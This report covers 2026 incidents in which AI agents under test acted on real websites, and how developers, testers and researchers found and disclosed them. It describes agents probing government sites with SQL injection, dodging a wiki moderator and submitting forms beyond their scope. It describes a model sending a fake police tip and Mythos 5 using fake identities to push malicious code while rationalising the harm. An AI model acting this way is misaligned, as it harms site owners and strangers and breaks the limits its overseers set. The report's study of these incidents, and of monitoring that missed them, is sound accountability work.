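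The explanation is plausible, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs. But the five-paragraph notice it sent after four weeks was neither detailed nor complete, and it was wrong about the credentials. OpenAI was also still working out whom to tell. It notified Services Australia and the Victorian health department on 10 September, the New South Wales bureau on 18 September and the Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day Albanese publicly named the institute.

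OpenAI said the activity at the institute had not met its "disclosure thresholds", because the access seemed consistent with public use. It did not define those thresholds in the statement. The successful downloads may have been harmless, but the failed attempts to get around access controls were at least a near miss. Website operators would normally want to know that an agent had tested their defences, even if the defences worked.

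OpenAI promised to notify any further agencies "promptly and directly" with whatever information it had, and to send updates as it learned more. It said it had tightened network restrictions in its research systems and expanded monitoring. It also offered the affected agencies technical support and credits from a $1 billion cyber defence fund. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that OpenAI planned a taskforce of outside Australian experts to propose, before the end of the year, better rules for reporting such cases.

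Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, repeated the apology before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He said OpenAI had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that Kwon also told the committee the company was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

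Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) noted that by the time of the hearing, OpenAI had disclosed another incident, involving the New South Wales national parks service. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI gives prompt notice, as promised, if it published the dates when it found the activity and told the affected organisation in each new case.

### Shorter delays elsewhere

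Three other cases from 2026 involved shorter delays, though the dates are less precise.

| Developer | Affected | Reported delay | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Services Australia (Medicare portal) | 83 days to notification, 97 to public disclosure | The prime minister announced it |
| Google (Gemini) | Three companies | Nearly two months | Google disclosed it when the Wall Street Journal asked |
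| Anthropic | Philadelphia police | About two months | Anthropic disclosed it on 9 October |
| OpenAI | A German wiki forum | Weeks | The press reported it on 7 September, and OpenAI confirmed it that month |

In the Philadelphia case, a Claude model being tested sent an invented tip about an unsolved homicide through a police website. Fortune reported in October that the model had sent the tip in July and that it was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage. The police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Their objection is understandable because detectives who took such a tip seriously could waste time on it or question an innocent person, and only Anthropic could tell them that a machine had made it up.

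Three days before the disclosure, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, had told the Australian committee that the company would have notified the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". The Philadelphia case does not necessarily contradict him, because the police counted the time Anthropic took to detect the tip as well as the time it took to report it. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July support what Orr said about notification, since the company reached two of the victims within days of discovering the break-ins. But the discovery itself had taken months, so the quick notice did little to help.

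Most of the Medicare delay also came before the breach was discovered. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on the day it documented the breach, the agency would still have gone almost eight weeks without knowing. Some incidents may never be discovered. Orr told the committee that Anthropic had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems in hundreds of millions of transcripts, but he could not say whether customers had used Claude on those systems, because Anthropic keeps no data for some customers.

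The table cannot show the typical delay because it includes only incidents that eventually became public. Journalists helped expose two of the four. Incidents that companies have gone longer without disclosing would be missing.

### Early warning or a complete account

One of the two main arguments for waiting is that early findings are often wrong. A company searching billions of runs will find many suspicious events that turn out to be harmless. Even after weeks of work, OpenAI was unsure whether its agents should have been able to see the Victorian data. If developers reported every suspicion, agencies would spend time investigating false alarms and might take the next warning less seriously.

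The second argument is that publishing details of an unfixed flaw helps other attackers. This is a good reason to delay public disclosure, and it justifies some of the time the Australian government took after 10 September. But the system's owner should still be notified without delay, because it cannot repair a weakness it does not know about. OpenAI knew for at least 29 days of a way into a government server that someone else might also have found. Services Australia was working on repairs within days of learning about it, and the government later closed the portal and moved its data to a safer system.

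Staged notice also deals with most of the first problem. The company sends a short warning as soon as it has good reason to think its agent got into someone's system, then sends details as the investigation continues. The warning needs to identify the system, the date and the method, state whether the way in is probably still open, and separate what the company has confirmed from what it has not. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare portal incident by 12 August, so the company probably had most of this information by then.

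Services Australia received a single notice after a month, containing a reassurance that OpenAI had to withdraw publicly 18 days later. A warning in August might well have contained the same mistake about credentials, but Services Australia would have known that the findings were provisional and that more were coming.

The same reasoning applies inside government. On 14 September the chief information security officer of Services Australia gave other technology executives at the agency "an initial heads-up" about a possible vulnerability. The Australian Signals Directorate heard only the next day, after the agency had confirmed the flaw, and the Prime Minister's office heard several days after that. Like OpenAI, though on a smaller scale, Services Australia waited until it was certain before telling anyone outside. The directorate knows more about cyberattacks than a welfare agency does,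 and could have helped verify the flaw if it had known on the Friday.

Early notice has drawbacks. The first warning has to reach someone who can act on it, so a developer needs a named contact and should follow up if nobody replies. More people also learn of the incident before the facts are settled, which makes leaks more likely and gives each side more reason to fear that the other will go public first, as the staff in Canberra did. The company and the agency could reduce that risk by agreeing on a publication date when they first speak.

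## How do incidents come to light when nobody reports them?

Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually wrote to it. Other 2026 incidents came to light without such a notice. Hobbyists and researchers found some in the logs of unrelated websites, and companies found others by reviewing their own records. Nobody knows how many remain undiscovered. In *Deviant Machines*, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) analysed 18 incidents involving AI agents, but they warn that the known record is "selected by disclosure" and do not estimate how often such incidents occur.

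### Traces on other people's websites

In May, agents began posting lists of links on DseWiki, a dormant German wiki for software developers. According to Willison's timeline, a moderator noticed on 2 June and started cleaning up what looked like spam. Two weeks later, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. They worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and made backup copies with names starting "ZZZ". They stopped on 22 June, apart from a brief return in early July.

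Fortune (2026) reported that about half the accounts had names referring to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher, though anyone can register a name like that. Stronger evidence of a link to OpenAI is that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses came to the wiki. Willison presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down. If so, its staff had known about the wiki for more than two months by the time outside researchers exposed the activity in early September.

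Others quickly joined the search. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to an AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Within hours Wiedermann-Möller was sharing new sites. A volunteer group called Swarmchasers has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Researchers found traces on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and on a Vanderbilt University statistics page, where the agents' queries had left somebody's access key in a public log, among other places (Fortune, 2026). Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI found 18 previously undisclosed sites and thought it "almost certain" that there was more, The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* reported.

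### What Transluce found, and how sure it was

Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI models, looked furthest back in time. It searched the records of urlquery.net, a security service that opens a web address for a user and reports what it finds. An AI agent that cannot open a page directly can ask urlquery.net to open it, and many of these requests leave a public record.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, released tens of thousands of requests that appeared to come from agents. One agent, looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics on 6 March, requested the data directly, then tried a service that turns web pages into text, and finally put a custom program into a web address. From mid-April, thousands of requests used the same technique. In three cases agents resorted to hacking, although their tasks were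 ordinary searches for data.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported two more attempts. This time the team also used Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that agents had been using to fetch pages.

| Target | Date in 2026 | Attempt | Evidence pointing to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library | 25–26 May | Common attacks on databases and private files | No direct link |
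| Data USA, a public statistics site | 28 May | A few probes | Same targets, methods and timing as the wiki agents, which OpenAI confirmed were its own |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | 13 attack requests among 899 | Similar methods only; Transluce does "not confidently attribute" it |
| US Department of Education | 17 June | A database probe amid more than 200,000 requests | A tag beginning "oai" on more than 10,000 requests |
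| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | A few probes | Same link to the wiki agents; OpenAI later acknowledged the activity |

AI agents added "OR 1=1" to a request for one state's data on the Education Department's website. Because that condition is always true, a badly built site might have released every record. The attempt failed, and the department said it had seen no effect on its services. The requests matched a question about the ratio of school counsellors to pupils reported as victims of racial harassment, which appears in DeepSearchQA, Google's public test of web research.

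The "oai" tag makes OpenAI the most likely source but does not prove it. Other developers can run the same public test, and their agents behave in similar ways. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes an October report that models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark runs. Transluce listed both the model and its operator as unknown in another case that month.

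Transluce was right to be more cautious about Canada, where the agents were looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 and left no such tag in the evidence it described. The Canadian government said it had no sign that anyone had compromised its systems. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

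The Australian attempt is the best example of what outsiders can add. OpenAI had thought the activity too minor to disclose, but told the institute about it on the same day that Transluce published its evidence of attempted hacking. It is unclear whether OpenAI knew the report was coming.

Transluce also showed that agents were behaving this way earlier than anyone had reported. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack begins on 8 May, and the attacks on the package registry RubyGems began on 5 May. The Thai request came two months before either. Cable and colleagues found weaker signs from November 2025, in bursts of requests for theme park statistics and Thai government data. They were less confident that the same agents made these requests, which were simple enough that a person with a script could have made them.

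Outside investigators can miss a lot. Transluce could see only what passed through services that keep public logs, and urlquery.net also allows private scans. The team saw no sign that any of the hacking attempts succeeded, but could not rule out that some had succeeded by another route. They also lacked the agents' written reasoning, so they had to infer each task from the data the agents requested. Other traces keep turning up, such as the alleged scans of a United Nations data site reported in late September in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (Hale, 2026).

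### What companies find in their own records

Developers can search transcripts that outsiders lack, but they can still miss incidents. Anthropic used an AI agent to save time in its July search for relevant transcripts, and the agent overlooked a set in which Claude had internet access. Staff noticed the missing set in August while gathering material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The set contained a fourth break-in, carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, months before the three that Anthropic already knew about.

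Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

The number of items under review is a poor measure of harm. Anthropic flagged about 2% of the transcripts, and fewer than one in two million of the flagged transcripts showed a break-in of that severity. If a developer says it is examining tens of thousands of episodes, readers need to know what it counts as an episode. It could be a confirmed intrusion, a blocked attempt, or just a web address in a log.

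Totals also depend on what counts as one incident. The Education Department received more than 200,000 requests, apparently from agents answering a single question. AISI stressed that the 19 unsanctioned actions in its July test were not 19 separate incidents, because most came from one sustained effort by one agent. Lemieux and Abouzeid count a departure from the rules once, however often the agent repeats it. Developers have no shared counting rule, so their totals are hard to compare.

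A severity threshold can also keep many incidents out of a report. A month after saying it had found nothing else as bad as the four break-ins, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* on 9 October. This second review covered actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to stop just before that step, and another sent the invented tip to Philadelphia's police. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

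The two statements are compatible, since a false tip is less serious than breaking into a company's systems. But a reader in September could easily have taken "no other cases of similar or worse severity" to mean there was little else to find.

Disclosure by one organisation also leads others to look for incidents. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, the testing organisations Irregular and AISI reported further cases (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Irregular was also the firm behind the faulty test environment in Anthropic's cases. According to OpenAI's explanation of one of the new cases, quoted in Willison (2026), Irregular had mistakenly left an OpenAI test connected to the internet. The test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real domain, so the model exploited a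 real website.

### Two accounts of the British test

AISI's report is a rare case of a government body disclosing a failure in its own test. In it, AISI admits mistakes beyond the open internet connection. In some runs it had misconfigured the prompt, so the agent wrongly concluded that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training did not need the instruction. It had no monitoring designed to watch the runs in real time. It had earlier judged the risk of internet access acceptable, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

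The institute published all this a week after the alert. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it also paused its most dangerous cyber tests and began resuming most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and adding live monitoring. By then it had begun searching for earlier cases in about 40,000 past transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

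The weakest part of AISI's report is its claim to have found the incident in "a controlled evaluation". The agents had been acting against strangers on the internet for days, and AISI itself wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, published its own analysis on 23 October, alongside a follow-up from AISI. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which Mythos 5 went beyond the test. This agrees with AISI's figure of ten out of 122, which covered all models and included one run by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the resulting rates, 21% of Mythos 5 runs and 8% of all runs, leave very different impressions. AISI gave the number of Mythos 5 runs in August, so a careful reader could have worked out the higher rate.

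Anthropic and AISI each had an interest in stressing the other's part. Anthropic pointed out that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and turned off the safeguards, and AISI pointed out that nearly all the bad behaviour came from one model. But neither used this as an excuse. AISI conceded that its design choices had partly enabled the behaviour, and Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

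In August, AISI had left open whether the agent, Mythos 5, knew it was dealing with real people. It had called its targets "personas", which might have meant that it thought they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the attack in a simulation. They stopped the agent just before it submitted the malicious code and edited the summary it was using to keep track of its work, adding evidence that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet.

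After about four such edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. It often justified the attacks with bad arguments, such as that the maintainer must be an AI because there was a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants.

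Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model reasoned its way to the conclusion that its plan was acceptable. This makes an honest misunderstanding much less likely to be the whole explanation. The experiment is limited because the replay was itself a simulation, and the model may have suspected that. Six of the seven models tested often attacked after saying that doing so would harm real people, but when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

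AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think Claude Opus 5.5 may have improved partly because it detected the test. The training explanation would suit Anthropic, which sells the newer models, so outside evidence would help most on this question.

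The two analyses are not fully independent, because the organisations worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings. AISI is now giving METR access for a separate review. Järviniemi and colleagues also note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed the behaviour in Anthropic's own earlier incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. A company that uses AI to search millions of old transcripts could miss incidents for the same reason.

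### What insiders can reveal

Employees may know about incidents that left no public trace and their company has chosen not to disclose. The main AI-specific protection for these employees in the United States is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person inside the company. Large developers must also offer an internal channel for anonymous reports.

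The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a contractor at an outside testing firm would not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law's own requirements, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who knew that agents had overrun a German wiki might well not be protected. California's general whistleblower law protects people who report suspected lawbreaking, but much of what agents did in 2026 may not have broken any rule that applies to developers. Neither law is designed to protect someone who goes to a journalist.

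A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further than SB 53. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would cover contractors as well as employees, and would protect those who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, even if the danger is not catastrophic, as SB 53 requires.

Company policies matter because confidentiality agreements can silence staff whom no statute protects. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing employees could lose their shares if they criticised the company, and it later published a policy on raising concerns. Anthropic says its agreement with METR over the 2026 break-ins at Anthropic permits employees to share confidential information with the investigators, initially for eight weeks. An employee who thought the official account of those incidents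 was wrong could tell the investigators while the agreement lasts, but it doesn't cover other incidents.

Insiders have so far contributed more warnings than incident reports. In February 2026, Axios' *AI+* (2026) described experts at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies going public with their fears, some of them resigning in protest. General warnings about where the technology is heading give outsiders little to check. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more specific claim in 2024, when he told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it after the article appeared. No comparable disclosure seems to have exposed any of the 2026 agent incidents described here.

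### Estimating the number still missing

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and later counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture and recapture, can estimate how many incidents are missing from two overlapping lists. The smaller the share of incidents on the second list that are also on the first, the more are probably missing from both.

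Here is an invented example. Suppose a developer lists 40 incidents and outside researchers list 30, with 12 on both lists. The developer has caught 12 of the researchers' 30, or 40%. If it has caught the same share of all incidents, its 40 must be 40% of the total, which is therefore 100. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ number on both

Together the two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 would remain unseen.

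The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an incident's chance of being on the other. This is doubtful for AI incidents because the people making the lists react to each other. Companies search their records after a press report, and researchers follow up on company disclosures. This inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If publicity raised the overlap in the example from 12 to 20, the estimated total would fall to 60, with only 10 of those unseen.

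It is just as easy to overestimate the total. Yoon's 18 websites were all "previously undisclosed", so none would overlap with the sites already known, and the estimate would be infinite. An analyst would need Yoon's full list, including any sites that others had found first. The analyst would also need a common definition of an incident and enough detail to tell whether two entries describe the same event.

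Anthropic's searches show how misleading the formula can be. The company knew of four break-ins before its larger scan, which found the same four. The formula would therefore estimate a total of four with none missing, but Anthropic ran both searches on its own transcripts and looked for similar signs, so both could have missed the same cases. Comparing its results with an outside list would be a better test, but could still miss incidents because some are much harder to find than others. An agent's edits to a public wiki may appear on both lists, but if an agent quietly reads a private database for a customer whose data the developer does not keep, the incident will almost certainly appear on neither.

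## What has the Pentagon said about AI and the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military was using AI at the time to help choose and rank targets, but has said very little about whether AI contributed to this strike. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that AI tools helped his staff sift data and that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), the office of Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, referred questions about AI and the school to Central Command, which declined to comment.

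It is therefore still unclear whether the strike was an AI incident. In the agent cases, outsiders could compare a company's account with website logs and the victims' records. But the military that fired the missiles holds the most useful records of the Minab strike, and most of what the public has heard about the cause comes from anonymous officials.

### The strike and the death toll

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, stood on land that was once part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, the Iranian force that answers to the supreme leader. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) is the fullest account of the morning. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 am, and teachers in Minab phoned parents to come for their children. Some families had already left when the missiles arrived. The agency found that munitions had hit at least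 five buildings in the compound, but could not verify how many hit the school. The time of the strike is also uncertain. The provincial governor put it at around 10.45 am, but a father who was waiting outside told the Washington Post that he did not get there until about 11.20.

Estimates of the death toll vary widely. The Associated Press collected several of the figures below, and the Washington Post and Global News reported others. The prosecutor's count comes from *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), an article in Crust News, a small partisan outlet.

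| Who counted | When | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital doctors, as relayed by a Minab resident | 28 February | At least 108 |
| Iranian state media | 1 March and soon after | About 150, then 168 |
| A UN panel of experts, citing reports | 4 March | More than 160 children |
| Iranian state media | By 11 March | At least 175 |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | By early July | 157 identified, including 123 children; possibly up to 168 in total |
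| Minab's prosecutor | Final count | 156, including 120 pupils |

The prosecutor's final figure is lower than the later ones that state media broadcast. Airwars identified victims from open sources and came within one of the prosecutor's total, so 156 or 157 is the best-supported figure. By the summer, however, 168 had become a national symbol in Iran. The football team wore the number on pins when it arrived at the World Cup, and Iran's negotiators called themselves "Minab 168". Iran had its own reasons to control the story, and it made checking difficult by shutting down the internet on the first day of the war. Victims' families also feared punishment for speaking out.

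### What officials said, and what was known

Two accounts, both based on unnamed officials, indicate that the US military had early evidence that it was responsible. An official told the Associated Press that the military knew at once that it had carried out strikes in the area, but needed time to verify that one had hit a school. Bloomberg reported in September that some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to a newsletter summary, Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). Bloomberg based its investigation on officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. The two accounts could both be true, because different parts of the military may have learned different things at different times.

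On 5 March the public first heard that the United States was probably responsible, when Reuters reported the results of an initial military inquiry, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Two days later President Donald Trump blamed Iran. The New Republic and ProPublica recorded the earliest official statements in the table, and The New York Times (2026) recorded the White House's response to the newspaper's 11 March report.

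| Date | Official statement | Reported by | What was known or reported by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Central Command was "looking into" reports of civilian casualties | The New Republic | The military knew it had carried out strikes in the area |
| 7 March | Trump: "done by Iran". Hegseth, standing next to him: under investigation | ProPublica | Reuters had reported that US forces were probably responsible |
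| 8 March | Hegseth: still investigating, but "we never target civilians" | Washington Post | New video appeared to show a Tomahawk, a US cruise missile, hitting a building near the school |
| 9 March | Trump: the Tomahawk is "very generic" and "sold to other countries" | Washington Post | Only a few US allies have Tomahawks; Iran and Israel do not |
| 10 March | Hegseth: the Iranians "fire missiles from schools and hospitals" | Washington Post | His office offered no evidence when asked |
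| 11 March | White House: the investigation is still going on | The New York Times | The press had the preliminary finding of US responsibility |
| May | Cooper: the inquiry is "complex" because the school was on an active missile base | Stewart and Ali | Satellite images showed that a wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years |
| 24 June | Trump: "I don't think it was us" | Stewart and Ali | The preliminary finding had been public for three months |
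| 13 July | Pentagon: "The investigation is ongoing" | Stewart and Ali | Investigators had finished much of their work |
| September | Pentagon: the incident remains under investigation | Erfan | Officials told Bloomberg the report had been all but complete for months |

Hegseth's answer on 7 March was accurate but incomplete. Trump's was almost certainly wrong, and he gave no evidence for it. He spoke a day before the Tomahawk video appeared, and nobody has shown what his staff had told him by then. But Reuters had already reported the opposite, and he kept questioning American responsibility after the video appeared.

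The preliminary finding came out on 11 March through unnamed officials who spoke to the New York Times and the Washington Post. The officials, who also appear in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026), said that US forces had carried out the strike, probably because of an intelligence error about the target. When a reporter asked Trump about the New York Times article, he said, "I don't know about that."

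Officials have since come close to accepting responsibility but have not done so. According to Crust News, Trump had said by June that "Mistakes are made. War is nasty" and that nobody had done it on purpose. But on 24 June he said he had seen nothing to make him believe that the missile was American, and that he had not read the Pentagon's report. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026), an article in another newsletter, reports that Cooper conceded on 19 May that the military's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. If he did, it was the closest thing to an official admission. In July the Associated Press wrote that the administration had still not directly accepted the blame.

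### Where the investigation went

Central Command commissioned the investigation into its own strike. According to a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, the Pentagon assigned the work to a general from outside the command, and lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April, which Central Command has held since. The inquiry may have been independent, but the command under investigation controlled what happened to the findings.

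The military also put off the intelligence review that would normally follow such a strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's July reporting. Crust News, citing the same reporting, writes that nobody ever ordered the review. An official told CNN that Central Command had blocked others from looking into the strike.

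On 13 July more than two dozen senators, led by the Democrat Kirsten Gillibrand, asked the Pentagon to release the findings within a week. They wanted an unclassified report, a briefing for Congress and a plan to prevent a repeat. They noted that, if Iran's figure of more than 175 dead is right, the strike killed or injured more civilians than any other single incident involving US forces since 1991, when American bombs hit an Iraqi shelter by mistake. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told the Associated Press that he also expected a full report and that Congress had not received enough information.

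A UN fact-finding mission published its conclusions first, on 17 September. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reported that the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that the strike was a war crime. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says the mission rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and describes this as a finding that the US intentionally targeted the building. Even so, the people who chose the building may not have known it was a school. The crime the mission named was launching an indiscriminate attack, and planners can hit the building they aimed at while being wrong about what it is.

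The State Department said it did not consider the UN report credible. In a legal analysis, *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) argues that the mission could have said more to make a convincing case. The US government could have helped the mission test its conclusions, but according to Shalev it did not answer three letters from the investigators.

Bloomberg published its account of the Pentagon's review three days after the UN report. In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold the review until after the 3 November midterm elections at the earliest. IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) also covered the plan. By early December there was no sign that the Pentagon had released the review or that the administration had formally accepted responsibility. Hegseth had said in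 June that the review would come out "when the appropriate time is right". In 2021, by comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to admit that a US missile had killed ten civilians in Kabul.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of thousands of potential enemy sites. Each site has a reference number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for Minab was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. Before a strike, planners nominate a site as a target, legal advisers review it, and a commander, usually a three-star general or admiral, approves it.

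Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that staff would normally recheck each target in the last day or two before a strike. If something seemed odd, they could ask for image-analysis software to compare satellite pictures taken at different times. It is unclear whether anyone did this for Minab.

Staff use the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, at several of these stages. It combines surveillance, sensor, logistics and intelligence data in one program for planning strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, which Google designed to help analysts search huge amounts of video. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees objected to the military work, according to Defense One (2026). The Washington Post reported that during preparations for the war with Iran, Maven suggested targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by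 importance. It also helped assess strikes afterwards.

Anthropic's Claude is one part of Maven. Albergotti says Claude is used to scan and summarise documents quickly. In GZERO Media (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson says that language models such as Claude raised the number of targets Maven could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. She warns that the process is now so fast that staff are losing the ability to check the system's output.

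The database entry for Minab was wrong before any of this software used it. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by early 2016, and that the school had an outdoor play area by 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

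The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020, but an automated replacement is years behind schedule. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it. The analyst's discovery could therefore be correct and on file without reaching anyone choosing targets.

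The age of the satellite pictures can't be the whole explanation for the strike, though many accounts blame it. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But according to Erfan, Bloomberg found that a 2018 satellite image already showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If staff had a picture from 2019, they either didn't look at it closely or didn't compare it with the label in the database.

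Other safeguards could have caught the mistake. The military has an optional procedure, target vetting, that checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, said there was no excuse for a command failing to verify its intelligence.

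The Pentagon also keeps a list of places its forces must not strike, such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in its civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that the list was known to be out of date and that Hegseth's cuts stopped the office's work on updating it. Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The school was easy to find because it had a website and, according to Albergotti, appeared in Iranian business listings.

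### Did AI cause the error?

In March, anonymous officials told the New York Times that the error was unlikely to be the result of new technology and blamed "human error in wartime", according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos. They thought AI might have prevented the disaster, since a closer look at the images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. Albergotti concluded that the early speculation about AI had been wrong.

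That conclusion was premature. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review had listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staff cuts. Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates what Bloomberg reported, because the Pentagon has published no finding and Bloomberg's sources named AI as only one of several causes.

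Much of the disagreement comes from people using "AI caused it" to mean different things. The evidence is weak for the most serious version, that Maven or Claude picked out the school as a target. The Arms Control Association writes that, according to a preliminary assessment by Central Command, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without enough human supervision. But the association also calls AI's role in the strike "unclear". A former senior defence official told the Washington Post it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a target list, because the United States had planned for a war with Iran for decades. Planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack, and it is not known whether the school was one of them.

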